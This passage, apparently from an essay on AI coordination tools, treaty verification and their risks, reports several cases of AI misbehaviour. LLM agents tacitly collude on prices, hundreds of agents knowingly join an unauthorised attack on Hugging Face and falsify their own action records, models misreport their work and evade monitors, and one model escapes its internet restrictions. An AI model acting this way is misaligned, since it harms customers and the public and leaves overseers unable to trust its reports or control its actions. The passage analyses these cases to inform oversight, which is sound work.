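Research on pricing shows that AI systems can also work against outsiders when nobody has conspired. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which Q-learning programs set prices for competing sellers. Such programs try different actions and gradually learn which ones earn the most. They consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the higher prices. The result held when the researchers changed the number of sellers or gave them unequal costs.

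These programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether real businesses would use them. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with language models, which need no special training. Two agents, each working for a different company, set prices for 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and wrote notes for its next turn. Its main instruction was to maximise long-run profit. Nobody told it to collude, or that its competitor was an AI, and the agents could communicate only through their prices.

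In this market, each unit costs 1 to produce. The table shows why high prices are attractive but hard to maintain. The last row comes from applying the researchers' demand formula.

| Prices in one round | Company A's profit | Company B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist would choose | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| A cuts its price to 1.66 and B stays at 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

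Company A gains about 7 in the round when it cuts its price. If B responds by competing and both prices fall to 1.47, A loses more than 11 in every round until prices recover. An agent that expects a quick response will therefore keep its price high.

In 2023 and early 2024, the team ran the experiment with GPT-4, 21 times with each of two sets of instructions that differed by only a few lines. One set repeated that the agent should protect profitability, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level. The first produced profits close to a monopolist's, and the second produced an average price of about 1.69 in the last 50 rounds. In February 2026, the team tried the first set on the much newer GPT-5.2, which charged an average of 1.79, about 22 per cent above the competitive price. The team has also found this tendency to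 price above the competitive level, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

The agents' notes suggest one reason, as some warned against starting a price war. The team went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with one of these warnings and asked it to set the price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039. Notes that recommended undercutting lowered prices by almost the same amount. These effects are small, but they show that an agent's notes can influence the price it sets.

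The evidence that the agents punished one another is weaker. Under the first set of instructions, when one agent's price was 10 cents lower, the other's was on average only about 1 cent lower in the next round. A response that small would hardly deter a competitor from cutting prices, though the average reflects ordinary fluctuations, and a large cut might provoke a stronger reaction. The agents may have kept prices high mainly to avoid a price war that the other agent would not have started.

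When an agent with the first set of instructions competed against an agent with the second, both still charged more than the competitive price, and the one more inclined to undercut earned more. Instructions to value early profits over later ones had almost no effect. Agents have behaved similarly in other markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes agents that sold several products and divided the market between them.

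These markets are much simpler than real ones, where new competitors can enter and customers may go elsewhere. Fish and colleagues cite a study by Adams and others which found that profit margins grew faster at companies using AI pricing. Collusion could explain this, but so could better pricing by each company on its own. On the other hand, real agents may be able to send each other messages. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by Andon Labs in which language models used messages to collude.

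Nobody in the pricing experiments had to be dishonest. Competing merchants could each ask an AI system whether it would collude, as the team asked GPT-4, be told that it would not, and still end up charging customers more. This is difficult to prosecute because the companies may not know what strategy their agents have adopted. The agents would also be doing what their principals asked, which was to make money, so making an agent loyal to its principal does not protect outsiders.

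In an arms race, a delegate that holds back because it fears retaliation would be welcome, since people hope AI will help the United States and China show the same restraint. But when two companies hold back from cutting prices, their customers pay more. Two AI companies' agents could likewise settle into doing less safety testing, each expecting the other to follow, which would put the public at greater risk.

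The results also cast some doubt on the plan to protect armed forces by using several suppliers, because separately owned AI systems can coordinate without an agreement. But the pricing agents were pursuing profits for their owners, so the experiments are not evidence that AI systems would join together to betray their owners.

### Treaty monitoring as surveillance

A verified agreement on AI could give governments a new way to dominate their own citizens. Under Plan A, inspectors monitor the data going in and out of data centres. The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this would make it technically trivial for governments to see almost everything people do with AI. By then, people might use AI to run businesses, design products and plan political campaigns, so the monitoring would reveal far more than today's search histories. Plan A also bans new advanced open-weight models,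 which people could otherwise run on their own computers.

Plan A does allow some use of AI with zero data retention, meaning that the company running the AI does not store the conversation. According to the post, the plan caps the world's computing for each level of privacy as follows, in units equal to one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Level of privacy | Maximum computing | Share of the largest cap |
|---|---|---|
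| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| Probabilistic zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
| No such protection | 100 billion | 100% |

The post also argues that governments could easily drop these protections. Plan A has elaborate arrangements to stop the United States and China from leaving the deal, but nothing comparable to make either respect privacy. Each government inspects the other because it fears a secret AI project, so it has little reason to complain if the other reads its own citizens' conversations.

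Plan A's reply accepts that the two governments might begin with the plan and move to a more authoritarian version. It argues that most alternatives would be worse, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how it was trained and regulated. It adds that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with far more private use. If so, it is hard to see why the caps on private use should be so tight.

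Another commenter thinks that no amendment would be enough. He argues that for any plan that avoids concentrating power, there is a very similar one that gives more power to whoever carries it out, and they would always choose that one. This goes too far, because governments are not single actors. Courts, legislatures and opposition parties would lose power under the second plan and could resist it. But the argument explains why privacy can't depend on the goodwill of the two governments that sign.

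A better safeguard would be to limit what the monitoring equipment can do. A sealed AI inspector could read the traffic and report only treaty violations, so that no official saw ordinary conversations. The danger would then depend on who could change the questions the inspector answers. An inspector that can look for banned training runs can also look for critics of the government, and 31 yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one person among 1.4 billion. A government would find it harder to quietly add a question about its critics if each change needed the approval of a court or legislature as well as the rival state.

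The same technology can help citizens watch their governments. Forethought suggests letting AI systems compare an institution's public claims with its internal records and report inconsistencies without publishing the records. Its example is the British Post Office, where a faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. Oversight bodies with legal access to such records could begin using these tools now, but broader access would probably require new laws, which the institutions might resist.

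### What separates cooperation from domination

Early access matters because an organised group can use its advantage to stop others from organising. Forethought expects coordination tools to help wealthy users first if nobody intervenes, since careful AI negotiation may need a lot of computing power. It also expects diplomats to adopt them more slowly than businesses. Companies might therefore coordinate through AI well before the governments that regulate them do. One policy in *AI 2040*, which even the plan's critic likes, would narrow a related gap by limiting how much more capable a company's internal AI can be than the AI it offers the public.

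Secrecy is harder to judge, because honest negotiators need it too. Forethought describes this dilemma for a service that would match people with similar aims. If the service shared its users' wishes widely, companies and states could exploit them, but if it kept everything private, criminals could use it to find partners. For negotiations, a sensible compromise is to keep the bargaining private and publish the final terms. Two governments with a legitimate treaty would lose little, while a cartel would risk prosecution. Parties could still publish a decoy agreement and keep the real one secret, as the AI systems do in *AI 2027*.

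An honest mediator can also harm outsiders if its job is only to satisfy the parties. Suppose two AI companies would each gain 10 by skipping a safety test, and the public would lose 50. A mediator that considers only the companies will recommend skipping the test, while one that counts everybody will reject the idea because it produces a net loss of 30. Someone, such as a regulator, a legislature or an AI delegate acting for the public, has to tell the mediator about the public's loss. Giving every outsider a veto would make agreement nearly impossible, but outsiders could at least have the right to see a proposal and object before it takes effect.

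Equally capable AI agents help the bargaining parties themselves get a fair deal. Ammann hopes that AI will make mutually beneficial bargains much easier to make, but concedes that people who start with more will usually gain more. In her example, Alice has 2 units of resources, Bob has 1, and both double their resources every year. Alice always has twice as much as Bob, but Bob reaches each level just one year after Alice, which may be acceptable.

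This depends on their resources growing at the same rate. If a better AI delegate lets Alice multiply her resources by 2.2 each year instead of 2, she has more than five times as much as Bob after ten years. Bob is still far richer than when he started, but he may no longer be able to resist if Alice decides to take what he has.

However, equality between the parties does not protect anyone else. The pricing agents were equally capable, and their customers paid higher prices. Customers, citizens and smaller states would need capable agents of their own and the power to refuse a bad deal.

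### Building tools that favour defence

Forethought recognises these dangers and recommends building "defense-favoured" coordination tools, which help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack. It argues that society may need better coordination to get through the arrival of advanced AI, and that the tools are so useful that somebody will almost certainly build them. People who start early can influence which versions exist and how widely they spread. Forethought says it does not yet know which tools are best and has not seen a convincing analysis from anyone else.

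One objection is that builders can't control how a tool is used after they release it. A group could copy a public facilitator's software and run it in secret. Forethought's proposed "charter tech", which would search constitutions and company rules for weaknesses, could help citizens fix a loophole or help a president exploit it. One of Forethought's readers argues more generally that cooperation and collusion rely on the same basic technology, and that whoever controls it will hold power.

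The claim that somebody will build the tools anyway is only a partial answer to this concern. If the claim is true, a responsible group gains little by refusing to build them, but a malicious group may get a dangerous version whatever the responsible group does. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Forethought estimates that deliberate work might bring some tools forward by only a few weeks or months, and others by many months or years. The case for building is therefore strongest for tools that the market would neglect and that conspirators have little use for.

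Olson's argument helps to identify coordination tools that are less useful to conspirators. Five conspirators don't need software that can consult a million people, so a stolen copy would help them little. They have much more use for a confidential service that finds sympathisers, divides the gains and catches cheats. Public facilitation and wider access to charter tech are therefore safer places to start than secret negotiation.

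Confidential verification is the difficult case, because rival states may need it for an agreement on AI, but a cartel could also use it to enforce high prices. The risk of misuse depends heavily on its physical form. A software service that checks private sales records could spread easily. A treaty system with jointly examined equipment, sealed rooms and foreign inspectors would be expensive and conspicuous, so it would be of little use to people who need secrecy. It could still help a government spy on its own citizens, because the treaty would give the government a legitimate reason to install the equipment openly.

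## Whether the helpful uses arrive before the dangerous ones

Coordination tools that favour defence do little good if they arrive after the dangers they are meant to prevent. The table compares six uses of AI by what researchers have shown so far and what rival governments would still need before relying on them.

| Use | Demonstrated so far | Reliability it needs | Who must adopt it | Still missing |
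|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediating | Small groups of citizens moved closer together | Moderate, because the parties read every draft | All parties to the talks | Tests with participants who gain by lying |
| Negotiating | Agents closed small sales and simulated contracts | High if the agent can commit its side, moderate if people approve each deal | One party at a time | Protection against manipulation and stronger agents |
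| Forecasting | Rough parity with expert forecasters on short-term questions | Moderate, because outcomes reveal mistakes | Two leaders and their staffs | Evidence on long-range and conditional questions |
| Advising | Models played crisis games but advised no leaders | Moderate for raising objections, high for recommending action | One leader's office at a time | Trials with people as leaders |
| Inspecting | Parts of the process worked in small tests | Very high for a verdict, moderate for suggesting where to look | Both governments and their data centres | Secure equipment and a way to detect false records |
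| Binding | Designs only | Very high | Every agency that could break the promise | Proof that the agents in use follow the treaty |

Mediation, negotiation and forecasting are closest to ready, though mainly for low-stakes or short-term questions. Inspection and binding, which would do the most to address broken promises, are the furthest from use.

Dangerous capabilities have meanwhile advanced quickly. On 7 August 2026, weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI began releasing that model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September and called it the company's first to cross the critical threshold. With suitable tools and access,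 such a model could find new security flaws and devise attacks on secure systems without a person guiding each step. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks through software suppliers.

OpenAI released the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's safety document, which lists Astra as OpenAI's first externally released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets these thresholds and decides when a model has crossed them, so the dates mark when the company acknowledged a capability, not when it first appeared.

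Each helpful use is best compared with the particular danger it addresses. A sealed room for inspecting confidential data has to withstand the best available hacking AI. OpenAI says it already has a model with critical hacking abilities, but nobody has built a room secure enough for state secrets, so in this case the danger came first. A limit on AI development would mainly address the danger of AI that can automate all AI research, and an inspection system could still arrive before that.

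### How a few months could change the order

Forethought uses this kind of comparison to argue for differential development, speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that create it. When AI is improving rapidly, even a small speed-up can mean that a protective capability arrives before the danger it addresses.

Suppose that general-purpose models become good enough in month 0 to inspect a data centre's records, and good enough in month 8 to run a secret AI research project. If developers need six months to turn a general model into an inspection tool, and governments need another six to adopt it, inspections start in month 12, four months after the dangerous capability arrives. If preparation cuts each delay to three months, inspections start in month 6, two months before the dangerous capability arrives, without anyone having to slow that capability down.

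Developers could shorten the first delay by collecting genuine and forged records now, then training an AI inspector on them as soon as models are good enough. Evaluations also help, because developers can quickly improve what they can measure. Forethought suggests benchmarks for negotiation tools. It also sees a case for building software around today's models when the temporary improvement comes at a critical time, even if the next generation of models makes that software obsolete.

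How computing power is allocated matters more once AI systems do much of the research themselves. A few executives could quickly decide to raise the share of their company's research compute that goes to safety tools from 5 to 10 per cent. Those tools would then get twice as much compute, while everything else would lose only about 5 per cent.

Adoption may take longer than invention. 80,000 Hours points out that scientists had proven the technology behind mRNA vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines arrived only in late 2020. The example is partly encouraging because most of that delay came before the pandemic, and the vaccines followed within a year of its start. A crisis can create demand quickly, but a technology can meet that demand quickly only if the earlier work is already done.

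In principle, people could also reverse the order by delaying the dangerous capability. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argue in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* that speeding up the helpful one is usually easier. Anyone can build a useful tool without waiting for others to agree, whereas a developer that holds back may be overtaken by a competitor. Speeding up beneficial tools also provokes less opposition.

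OpenAI's decisions in autumn 2026 give some idea of how long a voluntary delay might last. In late September the company scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that its replacement came out less than two months later. By Forethought's reasoning, though, two months could change whether the helpful uses arrive before the dangerous ones, so short delays are also worth having.

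Supporters disagree about how much effort this work deserves. Forethought suggested in 2025 that perhaps 30 per cent of people working on existential risk should concentrate on it. 80,000 Hours would start with a few hundred thoughtful and entrepreneurial people, because it is still unclear which projects would help, and some could do harm.

### Why the head start might disappear

Helpful and dangerous uses draw on the same general abilities. 80,000 Hours warns that work on forecasting could also make AI better at planning, which might help it disempower people. Similarly, an AI that can spot forged records can show a forger what to correct.

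Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that some applications, including negotiation tools, are peripheral to general AI progress. Building them might bring powerful AI slightly closer by adding to the excitement about AI, or delay it slightly by drawing talented people away from other work. If a project brings an inspector forward by six months and the corresponding danger by one, the net gain is five months. But if a better forecaster requires better general reasoning, the project may bring both forward by similar amounts, and the gain may be close to zero. Work on datasets, legal preparation and secure equipment carries less of this risk.

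Another objection is that companies will build the useful tools anyway. OpenAI markets GPT-6.2 Astra for complex professional work such as financial modelling, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* describes OpenAI and Google advertising their results on legal and financial tasks. The same skills would help an AI read treaties and company accounts, so a charity that paid to develop these skills would probably change little.

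This objection is much weaker for treaty verification, which hardly anyone except governments needs. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that markets may take a year or two to fill even a profitable gap, which could be long enough to matter. They also accept that rapid progress can make early work useless, as happened to older translation software when deep learning arrived. They therefore prefer investments such as good datasets, which should outlast software written for one model.

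The history of the internet is a reason to doubt that better tools will improve collective judgement. A commenter on *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory* remembers the internet of the early 1990s as surprisingly cooperative, and says the decline began some time after Facebook's launch, when companies started optimising for engagement and learned that rage increased it. If that is right, the main problem was what companies chose to measure and reward, and an AI adviser rewarded for pleasing users could go wrong in much the same way.

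The internet has also produced at least one tool that improves judgement. Another commenter calls Community Notes, which lets X users add context to misleading posts, probably the most successful recent example. It relies on fairly simple algorithms, so improving judgement does not always require better AI.

Forethought expects early successes and failures to reinforce themselves. People with good tools for reasoning can more easily recognise other good tools, while people with bad information may not notice that they need better information. Societies have usually corrected themselves in time, but AI may change their information faster than they can adapt. This strengthens the case for starting early, but it also makes starting with the wrong tool more harmful.

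### A government one year behind

Even if developers build the right tools in time, governments may adopt them late. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, a government using year-old systems is three doublings behind. Its systems can complete tasks only one-eighth as long as those the best current systems can complete.

| How far the government is behind | Doublings missed | Its systems' reach compared with the frontier | Longest task if the frontier manages 32 hours |
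|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 1/2 | 16 hours |
| 8 months | 2 | 1/4 | 8 hours |
| 12 months | 3 | 1/8 | 4 hours |
| 24 months | 6 | 1/64 | 30 minutes |

How much the delay matters depends on whether anyone is working against the tool. A model that could summarise 50 people's opinions last year can still do it today. Douglas thinks society could already get much more out of existing models, and that Claude 4, released in 2025, might be good enough for uses that require everyone to have their own AI. But an older model is less useful as an inspector, because a government that wants to cheat can use the newest model to forge its records. If the inspector is a year older than the government's model, the government can carry out deceptions that take eight times as much work as anything the inspector can do.

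There is little public evidence on how far behind foreign ministries and arms control agencies are in adopting AI. One relevant case is the Pentagon's ban on Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model with restricted access. According to Semafor, the Pentagon reaffirmed the ban on the same day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. The ban shows that a government may go without a frontier system for reasons other than slow purchasing, though it doesn't show that the Pentagon has fallen behind, since it could still use other companies' models.

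Developers can give defenders a head start by restricting who gets a new model first. OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Astra to businesses, so that they could deal with weaknesses in their software. In November, however, PYMNTS reported that models with comparable cyber capabilities went on open sale only two weeks after OpenAI had reserved its most capable cybersecurity model for vetted teams. Two weeks might help a well-prepared bank, but would not help a ministry that takes a year to approve new software.

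Even a finished repair can take months to reach the people who need it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool, while its AI agents were testing the company's defences. Brotli's source code had contained a correction since February, but the project had not yet released a new version, and nobody had realised that the fault was a security problem. A government could likewise have the means to fix a weakness in an inspection system but leave it in place because nobody had realised that it was a security problem.

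Douglas responds to the adoption problem by arguing that the most demanding uses need the fewest adopters. A tool for improving public debate may have to reach millions of people, while international coordination and the oversight of AI companies involve far fewer. Two governments could use an expensive AI mediator long before most citizens could afford one.

This is a good reply to worries about cost and scale, but with so few parties, each refusal matters more. If the United States and China each have an independent 50 per cent chance of adopting an inspector in time, the chance that both do is only 25 per cent. If one is ready in month 6 and the other in month 14, inspections start in month 14. By contrast, a public forecasting tool can help its first thousand users whether or not anyone else adopts it.

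The most capable help may also come too late. The commenter who compared AI with the internet was more optimistic about coordination by aligned AI once it surpasses top human experts at negotiation and politics. By then, a misaligned AI could use the same skills to manipulate the governments it advises. Douglas suggests testing weaker coordination systems so that people have some experience with them before stronger ones arrive.

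### Needing aligned AI to buy time for alignment

Governments could use AI to help them slow the race and give researchers time to solve alignment, but this plan is circular because an AI mediator or inspector must already be fairly well aligned to do its job. Forethought's hope of automating alignment research has the same problem, since an AI that pursues its own goals might produce research that makes it look safe.

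The most detailed public evidence about current reliability comes from an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the investigators learned during six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

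OpenAI had given its agents a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Mistakes in the test made some tasks impossible. Roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Many also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.

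These findings matter for any treaty that depends on several AI systems checking one another. A second inspector adds little if it secretly coordinates with the first, and if both could alter their own records, human investigators might not find out.

An agent in a hacking test has more reason to look for forbidden shortcuts than one drafting a compromise. The agents in the incident also included an internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. We therefore can't infer from the incident how often an AI mediator would misbehave, but it shows that hundreds of agents can knowingly exceed their instructions when they cannot otherwise reach a goal.

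OpenAI found related problems in a model it had intended to release. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe. In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from giving up on difficult tasks.

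That trade-off would be acute for an AI inspector. It should keep asking about 1,000 missing chips when officials give evasive answers, but it must never open a file that the treaty puts off limits. It would miss violations if it were too timid, but overstepping could cause the diplomatic crisis the treaty was supposed to prevent.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the model shows that testing can catch such faults before release. But newer models are not always more reliable than older ones. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, yet it was more likely to carry out unauthorised attacks in the British simulations. The two organisations ran different tests, so both results may be correct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

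According to the safety document for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores on increasingly misleading tests mean developers are losing ground. At the least, a government should not assume that next year's model will be a safer inspector just because it is more capable.

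Monitoring can make up for some of this unreliability. In September, one of OpenAI's research models got around its internet restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research later described a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators have not verified this.

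### Uses that tolerate unreliable AI

The circular problem is less severe when people can check the AI's work before they act on it. Wijk and colleagues had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". They still learned a great deal, because they could question the results and compare them with the transcripts.

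Governments could use an AI mediator that only drafts proposals, since each side can reject a bad one. A leader can ask several AI advisers to look for flaws in a plan without letting any of them choose it. An AI delegate is riskier, but ordinary software can block offers below its side's walk-away point, and officials can approve the final terms. Short-term forecasts are also fairly safe because outcomes soon reveal a bad forecaster.

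Even a poorly aligned AI inspector could be useful if it suggests where to look instead of deciding who is guilty. Suppose one of 100 data centres is breaking a treaty and human inspectors can visit ten. If they choose at random, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding the violator. Now suppose an AI chooses five of the ten sites and the inspectors choose the other five at random from the remaining 95. An honest AI has a 50 per cent chance of including the violator among its five, while a deceptive one always leaves it out.

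| How the inspectors choose ten sites | Chance of finding the violator if the AI is honest | Chance if the AI is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 10% | 10% |
| Five from the AI, five at random | about 53% | about 5% |

The inspectors do better with the AI's help as long as there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is honest. They would do much worse if they let a deceptive AI replace the visits. The advantage of using the AI also depends on it being unable to leak what it reads. Isolating it should limit leaks, but the September incident involved a model that was supposed to be offline, so the isolation would need to rely on more than software settings.

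Binding a government to an agreement requires more reliable AI than the other uses do, because the system has to act even when its own government wants it to stop, and requiring human approval would let that government block enforcement. The clearest example is Davidson's suggestion that AI systems could bomb data centres when they detect a violation. A model that sometimes exceeds its authority or misreports its actions should not have that power. Simpler devices, such as chips that stop working without a rival's permission, would be safer for now because engineers can test everything the devices can do.
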